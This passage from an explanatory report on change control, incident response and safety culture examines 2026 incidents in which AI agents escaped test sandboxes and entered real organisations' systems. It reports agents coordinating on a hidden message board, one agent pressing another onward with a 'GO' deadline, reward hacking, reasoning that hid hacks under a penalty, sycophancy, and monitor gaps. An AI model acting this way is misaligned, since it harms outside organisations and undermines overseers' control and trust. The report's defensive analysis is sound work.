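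Snook reconstructed the drift after the event, when it was clear which shortcuts had mattered. Most shortcuts are harmless and some improve on the rule, so finding one is not enough reason to ban it. It helps to ask who else relies on the rule. If supervisors at the robotaxi company stop closing flooded streets because the form takes too long, the software team needs to know. The team may have released a car that cannot recognise deep water, assuming that supervisors would keep the car away from it.

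Snook warned that responding with stricter rules can start the process again. Rules written after an accident are often too cumbersome for everyday work, and people soon find ways around them. Shortening the flood form would probably do more good than sending supervisors a memo ordering them to complete it.

### Anthropic's unchecked assumption

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that a basic precondition of some of its security tests had been false for months. In these capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three Claude models reached the open internet from exercises that a contractor, Irregular, had built, and then gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

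The prompt in every exercise told the model that it had no internet access. But the machines were online because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company knew. The false statement was worse than saying nothing about internet access, because it in effect told a model that came across a real company's website that the website must be part of the exercise.

Several ordinary checks could have exposed the mistake. Before the first run, somebody could have spent a few minutes trying to open an outside web page from a test machine. Anthropic says that real-time monitoring, or a more thorough review of the transcripts and network logs, would also have helped. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but in general it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)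 concedes that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and lists a process for verifying that configuration among the layers the company had needed. The Black Hawk crews had drifted away from a written check, but Anthropic's staff seem not to have had one.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found the three incidents among 141,006 runs, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and the organisations. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

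Although the response was quick, Casar (2026), a US congressman, complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest of the three incidents had gone undetected for about three months. He also wrote that the company had not answered his question about who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. The question matters because logs give very little protection if nobody is responsible for reviewing them.

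In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which it found in transcripts that its first search had missed. The incident happened in January 2026, so the gap was older than three months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. According to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*, the model in the January exercise accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to quit. A second misconfiguration prevented it from quitting, and it ended up in a third party's system. The stop mechanism therefore also belongs on the list of things to test before a run.

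Other companies had relied on the same contractor. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports that a Gemini model got into three companies' systems in May 2026, and that Irregular attributed this to the "same issue" that had affected Anthropic and Meta. Three large laboratories could each have tested the connection, but apparently none did so in time. Having more customers does not add independent checks if each of them trusts the supplier.

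### Whether a better prompt would have been enough

Anthropic first classed the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It thought Claude would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had made clear which systems were in scope. By September it had changed its view. Anthropic now says that it should not have used the models' written reasoning to make such strong claims about what they believed, and that the models had also been reckless and biased in how they read the evidence.

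Researchers reran parts of the incidents with edited evidence, and the results suggest that clearer instructions would have helped with some models more than others. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when they added clues that nobody had authorised it. Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on even when they made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A correct prompt would have been worth having, but only disconnecting the machines would have worked for every model. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

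The company now asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices that the company also follows internally. These practices closely match the parts of an SOP.

| Part | In the July incidents | Practice since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | The prompt stated that there was no internet access, and nobody tested it | Verify the isolation before every evaluation, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the task can be solved |
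| Limits | The prompt did not restrict where the model could look | State the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in every prompt |
| Stop conditions | In general, only automated reviews of a sample of transcripts after the runs | A monitor that knows the limits watches each run, ends it if the model breaks them, and alerts a person |

Anthropic's guidance tells partners to phrase a boundary as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as a claim about the environment. This is useful to anyone who writes prompts, because an instruction remains valid even if the environment differs from what its author expected.

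Requiring that a task be solvable is less obvious but just as sensible, because an agent that cannot reach its target tends to look for another way to finish. This is how the agent left the exercise in several of these runs.

The published practices call for verifying the configuration before every evaluation, but they are weaker on ownership because they don't specify whether Anthropic or the partner should do it. The original misunderstanding was between those two. The contracts may assign this task. If they don't, each side could again assume that the other has done it.

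When Anthropic tested its new tools on the old transcripts, the live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A separate monitor, which reads the models' reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. This monitor was therefore not independent of the model it was checking. A network log would have been a better second source because it records the connection regardless of what the model writes.

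### Training environments that outgrew their review

*Change control* is an organisation's process for deciding whether to allow a change to a system, testing it, recording it and keeping a way to undo it. Companies often apply it to the finished software and overlook what shapes that software. At an AI laboratory, this includes the *training environments*, which are automatically scored tasks that a model attempts repeatedly during reinforcement learning. If the scoring has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it and get the reward without doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

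Anthropic had reviewed its environments for several model generations, at first with a handful of automated classifiers and later by checking every environment before and during training. By spring 2026, its teams were producing environments faster than the process could review them. A person had to assess each environment that the monitors flagged, and flaws were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them.

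Anthropic found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. It tries hard to avoid this, because a model whose reasoning affects its reward may learn to hide what it is doing. Anthropic traced the accident to several misconfigurations and, while investigating, found other problems in code that had accumulated over time.

In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. One group rebuilt the underlying software and the review process so that every environment had to meet an agreed specification, while the environments' owners tested and repaired them. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated each one only after it was repaired and recertified.

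The freeze was probably the right measure, though a blunt one. If teams submit 100 changes a week and reviewers can handle 80, the backlog grows by 20 a week however conscientious the reviewers are. Stopping submissions lets the reviewers catch up, but the backlog will return after the freeze unless the organisation speeds up the review or limits how many changes its teams may submit.

The rebuilt process still let some flaws through. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms and left faulty environments in training for too long. Anthropic does not say how often this happened, but the mistake is easy to make. Suppose 100 of 1,000 environments are faulty, and a monitor flags 90% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. Reviewers would receive 90 correct flags and 90 false ones. A reviewer who has just dismissed several false alarms may well be quick to dismiss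 the next flag, especially if more are waiting.

Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It could also have a second person review a random sample of the dismissals without seeing the first reviewer's decision. That would show how often reviewers make mistakes, which the company needs to know to judge whether the new criteria work.

The amount of harm such flaws cause is less certain. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments known to be exploitable. In simulations, that model was more willing than the company's released models to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The experiment shows that bad environments can produce dangerous behaviour, but it used a far higher proportion of them than an ordinary training run would. In August, Anthropic suspected that remaining flaws had contributed to the July incidents. In September, it looked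 for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause, and the behaviour had not become more common during training. The case for reviewing environments is strong, but the link between their flaws and the July incidents remains a hypothesis.

### A penalty in the wrong place

Google had a similar accident, and its figures show how a faulty change can look like an improvement. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

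During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who tracked only the words would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the misapplied penalty, the frequency of the words stayed about the same, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

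The change acted directly on what reviewers were measuring. A company can make the same mistake with people. If it penalises remote workers for every answer they report as doubtful, they will report fewer, and the manager will not learn whether the answers have improved. Before approving a change, somebody should identify a measure that the change can affect only by solving the problem. In Google's run that measure was the model's solutions, and for the remote workers it would be planted cases with known answers.

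### Updates to products in use

A faulty change to a released product reaches the public at once. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive ideas. The company began to withdraw it three days later and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

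The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. As with Waymo's 2025 school-bus defect, testing each change separately would probably not have revealed the problem.

During OpenAI's review of the update, automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy that could have confirmed or refuted this warning, and it released the update because users in the trial seemed to like it. It later called that the wrong decision and said that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is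 qualitative.

That promise addresses the right weakness. People in a launch meeting usually give a number more weight than an impression, even when the number measures something else. Users' approval was a particularly poor guide here because people often enjoy flattery.

xAI's failure was simpler. According to the company's statement of 15 May 2025, somebody changed the standing instructions for its Grok chatbot on the social network X at about 3:15 the previous morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and the bot began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that the change broke its policies and that whoever made it had circumvented the review process for prompts.

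If one person can bypass a review in the middle of the night, the review works only when people choose to follow it. xAI promised to add measures to stop employees changing Grok's prompt without review, to publish its prompts, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Publishing the prompts takes little effort and lets outsiders notice odd changes. The company did not say who was responsible or how they bypassed the review, so outsiders cannot judge whether the new measures would have stopped them.

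The measures also did not cover every way a change could reach the bot. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages for about 16 hours, and xAI blamed an update to other code that fed instructions to the bot. Change control has to cover everything that can alter a system's behaviour, including code and settings that belong to another team.

Some faults involve no decision about the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes three infrastructure faults that made Claude's answers worse between early August and early September 2025. In one of them, some requests went to the wrong servers. The symptoms differed between platforms, which made the faults hard to recognise. Anthropic's internal checks did not catch them promptly, and it identified them only after many users had complained. Organisations therefore still need to monitor a system after they have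 approved its release.

### A short procedure for approving changes

A small organisation can run change control with a shared form and a weekly meeting. The following steps would have given each of these companies at least one more chance to catch its mistake.

1. **Describe the change.** The person who proposes it writes down what will be different and why. Prompts, scoring rules, network settings, staffing levels and a contractor's configuration all count as changes.
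2. **List what depends on it.** This includes other pending changes, monitors that engineers tuned to the old version, SOPs, training, and any error rate that the organisation measured earlier.
3. **Set the limits first.** Before testing, the owner records which results would block the release, and chooses at least one measure that the change does not act on directly.
4. **Test the combination.** Somebody other than the author tests the change together with everything else in the release, and checks each assumption about the environment on the machines themselves.
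5. **Approve by name.** One person signs. If a tester has a doubt that no measurement covers, the approver either waits for a test of it or writes down why the release should go ahead anyway.
6. **Lock the route.** The software accepts only changes that carry an approval. Returning to the last approved version needs none, because a delay there can prolong the harm.
7. **Release in stages.** A small share of users, cars or training runs gets the change first, for long enough to show the problems that the owner is worried about.
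8. **Look again.** On a date set in advance, the owner compares the results with the limits and updates the SOP.

Correcting a typo should not require all eight steps. The organisation can define a class of small, reversible changes that need only a second reader, but it should decide what belongs in that class before anyone is in a hurry. The length of an edit is a poor guide to its effect, since a one-sentence change to a prompt was enough to embarrass xAI.

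Several signs suggest that such a procedure is failing, and most of them are easy to count:

- The queue grows from month to month, or the time that reviewers spend on each change keeps falling.
- Reviewers approve everything. They may be receiving excellent work, but a few deliberately faulty submissions would settle the question.
- Reviewers dismiss warnings without giving a reason, or the person who dismisses a warning also owns the thing that triggered it.
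- Teams use the emergency route for routine work, which usually means that the normal route is too slow.
- The running system contains something that has no approval on record. A weekly automatic comparison between the two would find it.
- Users, journalists or another company's disclosure reveal faults before the organisation's own monitoring does.
- Two people give different answers when asked who verified a particular setting, or each of them names the other.

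## Raising the alarm and stopping the system

Some faults will get past any procedure for approving changes. When one does, the organisation must detect a signal that something is wrong, interpret it, report it to someone with the power to act, decide what to do, stop the system, and restart it only once the danger has gone.

Each can fail separately. Suppose cars from the invented robotaxi company start driving into floodwater. The response could then fail in several ways that better cameras would not fix. A remote worker may mistake the water for a camera fault, or may tell a supervisor who has no power to recall the fleet. The supervisor may wait for a manager who is asleep. The recall command may not reach cars that have lost their connection. Somebody may reopen the street because the rain has stopped, even though the street is still flooded.

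As early as 2023, *Deployment corrections* set out an incident response framework for dangerous models that pre-deployment checks miss. But the most serious incident so far began before deployment, in OpenAI's internal tests.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to look for solutions to their tasks. The table traces the human decisions, using OpenAI's technical report on the incident and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

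| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of disallowed internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not learn of the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
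| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control of a shared software service | They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known route |
| 7 July | The rebuilt service was working | They resumed the evaluations, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC |
| 11–13 July | No alert that led to the intrusion | The evaluations continued while agents broke into Hugging Face |
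| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed a security incident | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems | They began stopping the evaluation, and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

Two weeks before the intrusion, some OpenAI staff already knew about the message board and knew that agents were using a shared service to move through the network. The staff who responded on 27 June had found both. By 5 July, two groups of staff had seen the message board, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that it existed or understand why it mattered that the agents were communicating. In August, OpenAI was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response.

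Detection had failed too. OpenAI used monitors that read models' written reasoning on many of its main training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not on these evaluations. When OpenAI later replayed the incident, its upgraded monitoring system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

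That result is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight, so the replay is a poor guide to how the monitoring would handle something unfamiliar. More monitoring alone would also not have been enough, because the alert of 27 June worked and the people who investigated it let the run continue.

How the responders understood the problem may explain part of this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue. If the early July responders saw their own problem the same way, it was natural for them to block the hole and clean up. That would have been reasonable if the hole were the whole problem, but these agents kept looking for ways round their restrictions, so closing one route left them searching for another.

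The early signals should probably have triggered an earlier response. The isolation of the test was the main safeguard, the responders had evidence that agents were getting round it, and pausing one evaluation causes little disruption. In the on-call staff's defence, a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack, and the importance of that activity is much easier to see afterwards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the company as having missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI's technical report concedes that early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while its shorter account, published the same day, says they "should" have.

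The restart on 7 July may have mattered even more than the advice of 27 June. The evaluations had stopped, and the agents later escaped through a different flaw from the one OpenAI had just closed. Fixing that flaw was enough to get the service running again, but it was weak evidence that the agents could not escape another way.

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that known methods of controlling AI agents would have prevented the incident, and that companies need organisational changes to ensure they adopt such methods. The dates support the second point, because OpenAI already had a written process for detecting, triaging and reporting critical safety incidents. It published this process in its *Frontier Governance Framework* in late May, at about the time the team first saw the disallowed internet access.

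### Thirty minutes to show that an alarm is false

OpenAI announced new response rules in August 2026, some of them still in development. The rules include *severity triggers*, which define the behaviour that staff must escalate, such as attempts to get round a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents, and the response that each level of severity requires. They also clarify *decision rights*, which set out in writing who may pause, stop, restart or isolate a system and who arranges to notify outsiders.

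OpenAI's most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff are allowed to end the experiment themselves. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. It is also working on software that would end an evaluation when nobody answers the page.

The new rule is an improvement because it requires a pause when people are unsure. On 27 June, people were unsure and the run continued. Someone who pauses a colleague's work at three in the morning can now point to the rule instead of having to win an argument.

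The rule's weak point is the term "false positive". The June responders correctly determined that agents in an evaluation were causing their alert. A tired responder could close the alert on that basis, even though the activity was real and dangerous. The rule would be safer if it required evidence that no agent had crossed a boundary. It's also unclear whether an alert like June's, which came from a general security tool, would now count as severe enough to start the time limit.

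The 30-minute target for pausing is only part of the delay. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* reports that OpenAI is moving towards checking its main training runs at least every 30 minutes and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If OpenAI only just met all three targets, an agent could run for 90 minutes before the pause. That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took just under 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several clusters, but it may be too slow for a more capable model.

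On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training reached a public chatbot from an environment that should have had no live internet access. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, an alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Stan (2026) also reports the delay in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*.

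If the 30-minute rule applied, the run continued for about two hours after the deadline. The staff may have assumed that the automatic stop had worked, though that is a guess. Whoever gives a stop command needs a separate way to confirm that it took effect, such as checking that network traffic has fallen to zero. The organisation should also practise stopping a harmless run manually.

Stopping a system also requires knowing that it is running. After the July break-in, OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. It then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

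OpenAI was stricter about restarting in September than it had been in July. It paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking the system further to look for other gaps. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* adds that OpenAI would not resume training the model involved. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

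OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after a second pause, which lasted 11 days. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the upgrades made after the July attack had not been enough. By November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) described continuous tests in which teams of the company's strongest models try to reach the internet from inside. Such a test in early July might have found the second flaw before the evaluations restarted.

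### When to stop on an uncertain alarm

Whether to stop the system depends on how likely the alarm is to be real, how much loss a needless stop would cause, and how much harm could happen if the system keeps running while people investigate.

Suppose an evaluation raises an alarm during a run at a laboratory. Stopping the run costs $20,000 in lost work. If the alarm is real and nobody stops the run, the harm comes to $2 million. Staff can first spend 30 minutes checking the alarm while the run continues, which costs $500 of their time. If the alarm is real, the harm has a 5% chance of happening during the check, and otherwise they stop the run in time. If the alarm is false, they prove it 80% of the time and stop the run needlessly the other 20%.

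With p as the chance that the alarm is real, the expected costs are:

- **Carry on:** p × $2,000,000
- **Stop at once:** $20,000
- **Check, then stop unless the alarm is shown to be false:** $500 + p × ($100,000 + $20,000) + (1 − p) × $4,000

| Chance that the alarm is real | Carry on | Check for 30 minutes | Stop at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $4,616 | $20,000 |
| 2% | $40,000 | $6,820 | $20,000 |
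| 10% | $200,000 | $16,100 | $20,000 |
| 30% | $600,000 | $39,300 | $20,000 |

Carrying on is cheapest only if the chance that the alarm is real is below about 0.24%. From there up to about 13%, checking is cheapest. Above that, the laboratory should stop at once and investigate afterwards, so a stop can be justified even when the alarm is probably false.

A fixed 30-minute limit suits the middle range. If the chance of harm during the check were 50% instead of 5%, the laboratory should stop at once whenever the alarm had more than about a 1.5% chance of being real. An organisation that copies OpenAI's limit should first work out how much damage its own system could do in half an hour.

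The size of the harm is the hardest quantity to estimate, especially when much of it falls on outsiders. A company that counts only its own losses will set the threshold for stopping the system too high.

### How false alarms wear down a rule

Suppose the same laboratory does 10,000 runs a month, and agents break out in 10 of them. A monitor catches nine and wrongly flags 2% of the other runs, so the staff get about 209 alarms, of which 200 are false. The laboratory should check every alarm, though only about 4% are real. The checks will lead to about 40 needless stops a month, which will cost $800,000, and the researchers whose runs are stopped will complain.

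Under that pressure, the staff may start to dismiss real alarms, as Anthropic's reviewers did with faulty training environments. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because the staff would still answer every page within 30 minutes and fill in the form. But if they wrongly clear more than about 13% of real alarms, the laboratory would do better to drop the check and stop the system at every alarm.

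Laboratory evidence suggests that people ignore more alarms when more of them are false. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. Somebody who did that when 4% of alarms were true would ignore about 96% of them.

Professionals can respond well to alarms even when many are false. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined collision alerts at five US air traffic control centres, where nearly half the alerts were false. Controllers at the centres with more false alerts ignored more of them, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true ones or reacted more slowly. Controllers can check an alert against their radar picture, and they had often acted before it sounded. A responder at an AI laboratory who sees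 only the monitor's summary cannot make a similar check, so giving responders access to network logs may help more than reminding them to take alarms seriously.

Filtering also helps. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a sensitive first check that accepts some false alarms, followed by layers that remove many of them before anyone is paged. One of these layers is an AI agent that investigates the context. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that the first check does not flag for further review, to estimate what that check misses. Tom's Hardware, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are already investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

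### Whether people use the authority to stop

Many dangerous industries give workers *stop-work authority*, the right to halt a job that looks unsafe without asking a manager. US offshore oil rules adopted in 2013 give it to everyone on a facility when there is an imminent danger, and whoever receives the instruction must comply immediately. Only the person with ultimate authority on the facility may decide that work can resume. Dividing the authority this way is sensible because stopping work by mistake usually does far less harm than restarting it by mistake.

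Toyota made stopping even easier. *The Toyota Way* (Liker, 2004) describes how a worker who pulls the cord on an assembly line first summons a team leader, and the line stops only if the two cannot solve the problem before the car reaches the next station. A worker can therefore raise a doubt without taking responsibility for stopping the line. Similarly, under the 30-minute rule, the alarm leads to a pause unless somebody resolves it in time.

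The evidence on whether people use their authority to stop work is discouraging. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had this authority in April 2010, when the crew misread a pressure test and kept working. The well blew out and killed 11 people. In a survey a few weeks earlier, 46% of the crew members who took part felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, according to *Deep Water* (2011), the national commission's report on the spill. Fear may not have been decisive that night, because people who believe a test has gone well have no reason to stop.

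In a survey of more than 2,600 employees in several industries, respondents said they intervened in only about 39% of the unsafe acts they saw (Ragain et al., 2011). The firm behind the survey trains people to intervene, and the figure depends on memory, but employees are unlikely to have understated how often they spoke up.

Aviation has better data, because aircraft record what pilots do. Airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing and go round again if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast. In a 2017 report for the Flight Safety Foundation, Blajev and Curtis reported that pilots do so in about 3% of unstable approaches. Pilots have a measurable trigger for going round, full authority to do it and plenty of training. But most unstable approaches end in a safe landing, so crews learn from experience that the rule is stricter than it needs to be.

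Staff might also fail to follow a rule like OpenAI's. The company could check by counting how many severe alerts were still unresolved after 30 minutes, and in how many of those cases somebody paused the run. If the second number is much smaller than the first, staff are often not following the rule.

### Diffusion of responsibility

People are less likely to act when others could do so instead. In a classic experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968), students heard over an intercom what sounded like another participant having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% reported it before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

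When an alert goes to a shared channel, forty people may see it, and each may assume that the team that owns the run is dealing with it. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. It is unknown whether this happened at OpenAI in May. The usual remedy is to page one named person, then a second if the first does not answer within a few minutes.

Teams of AI agents appear to have a similar problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) studied why such teams can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, as agents in teams checked less and ignored or deflected problems more often. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification. Letting the agents chat as a group or criticise each other's work did not reliably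 help.

In the July incident, one agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Some other agents refused to take part, but the intrusion went on without them.

Anyone who runs a team of agents could easily name one of them safety lead. A person still needs to be able to stop the agents, because the lead may share the others' mistaken belief about what they are allowed to do. The finding comes from work tasks, and it may not hold for agents already trying to get round a restriction.

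### Telling the people outside

An alarm sometimes has to reach people outside the organisation because they may need to protect themselves. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

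One of these cases was July's false tip to the Philadelphia police. The newsletter *Profitable Panic* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Fortune reported that month that the police called the delay of more than two months unacceptable. The tip probably did little harm, because it had gone into a spam filter and an officer would have had to review it before it reached an investigator. But a false tip that reached a detective could have sent the police after an innocent person.

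Anthropic failed to detect the incident for at least 59 days, which was most of the delay. The remaining nine days came after it knew, and they are harder to excuse. In July, after finding that its models had broken into organisations' systems, the company had told those organisations within three days. It may have seen a spam-filtered form as less urgent, or wanted to finish the wider review first, but it could still have sent the police a short warning sooner.

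OpenAI took longer in one case. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal for health statistics and read non-public files, and the company took 84 days to notify the agency that runs the portal. A deadline for notifying outsiders should start when staff have good reason to think their AI system has accessed someone else's system. They can state in the first message what is still uncertain.

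### Writing down who decides

A small laboratory could put its decision rights on one page. This is an invented version that draws on the cases above.

| Decision | Who may make it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one run | Anyone who works on it or monitors it, including contractors | None. They give a reason within an hour |
| Declare a severe alarm false | The on-call responder and one other person, neither of whom owns the run | Evidence that the system crossed no boundary, within 30 minutes |
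| Stop every run of a model | The on-call responder | A second person confirms from the network logs that the runs have stopped |
| Notify an affected outsider | The duty manager | Within 24 hours of good reason to suspect contact |
| Restart | A named executive who is not responsible for the release date | A written account of the cause, a test for other routes, and a request to all teams for earlier sightings |

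The last condition is a response to the events of 7 July. If someone had messaged every team to ask whether anyone had seen the agents communicating or reaching the internet, the people about to restart the evaluations might have learned of the May sighting.

The page should also name a deputy for each role, since the executive will sometimes be unreachable. Pausing a run must not require two people to agree, because either could then block the pause. The laboratory should promise in writing that nobody will be penalised for a pause that turns out to be unnecessary. Staff will judge that promise by how the laboratory treats the first person who stops an expensive run unnecessarily.

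## Judging an organisation's safety culture

An organisation's *safety culture* is its shared values, beliefs and habits in dealing with risk. Staff's trust in a promise not to punish them for an unnecessary stop depends on this culture, which also affects how well every other method described so far will work. The NTSB traced several of the failures behind Uber's fatal 2018 crash to an inadequate safety culture, but it investigated after the crash and had the power to demand records. Judging a culture before anything has gone wrong is harder, because people find it difficult to describe their own habits and often have a reason to make them sound better than they are.

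### What an assessor looks for

The best evidence of an organisation's safety culture is what it did when safety required delay or spending. To see how well the organisation passes on bad news, an assessor can take several problems it already admits and date each step from the first person who noticed the problem to the first who could act on it. OpenAI would have failed this test on the agents' message board, because news of it never reached the leaders who handled the July break-in.

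An organisation can also receive bad news and change the wrong thing in response. Kroll and colleagues describe how Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test, found that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, and then altered core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, its customers rushed to withdraw their money, and it collapsed.

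An assessor should also ask for a list of every release in the past two years that safety staff tried to delay, with how long each delay lasted and who overruled them. An empty list is hard to interpret, because every release may have been ready or staff may have learned that objecting is pointless. Confidential interviews are probably the only way to find out which.

The useful numbers for near misses are how many were reported, how many were investigated, and how many led to a change. A fall in reports is good news only if people are still willing to report. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) cites a US audit suggesting that employees fail to report up to two thirds of workplace injuries, for reasons such as fear of discipline or of losing a reward. A near miss leaves no injury to explain, so people probably report an even smaller share of them.

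Pay and promotion show what managers reward. If bonuses depend on release dates, managers have a reason to treat a safety objection as an obstacle. If the head of product sets the safety team's pay, the team has a reason not to object. An assessor can compare how quickly safety and product staff are promoted, and find out what happened to the last few people who held up a launch. The numbers will be small, but colleagues will have noticed how those people were treated.

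### Surveys, interviews and documents

Many organisations begin with a survey. Strictly speaking, a survey measures *safety climate*, or how employees see their employer's approach to safety at the time. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024) compares climate to a mood and culture to a personality, which lasts longer and is harder to change.

The same paper describes a questionnaire from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, which 33 countries have used. Its 48 questions cover eight subjects, including reporting, procedures and management's commitment to safety. A neutral answer may mean that somebody is unsure, thinks the question is irrelevant or would rather not say. Some people remain cautious even though the survey is anonymous. Confidential workshops follow, to find out why people answered as they did.

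Interviews can uncover reasons and examples that the writers of a questionnaire did not anticipate. Rolfsen (2017), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, reports that interviews and questionnaires gave different results in a 2010 assessment of Norway's rail administration, and argues that questionnaires alone are not enough. A 2011 follow-up found that the administration had worked hard on improvements, but that this work seemed to suffer from much the same organisational weaknesses it was meant to fix. Interviews can also mislead, especially if managers choose who takes part or nobody looks for people who have already resigned.

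Documents are the easiest evidence to obtain. They can establish who signed a decision and when, but they leave out what people agreed informally, so combining methods is safer. DNV GL, a company that assesses and certifies industrial risks, assessed its own safety culture using a company-wide survey, accident and incident data, individual interviews and a review of its management system (Perry, 2016, *Can a company really measure its own Safety Culture?*).

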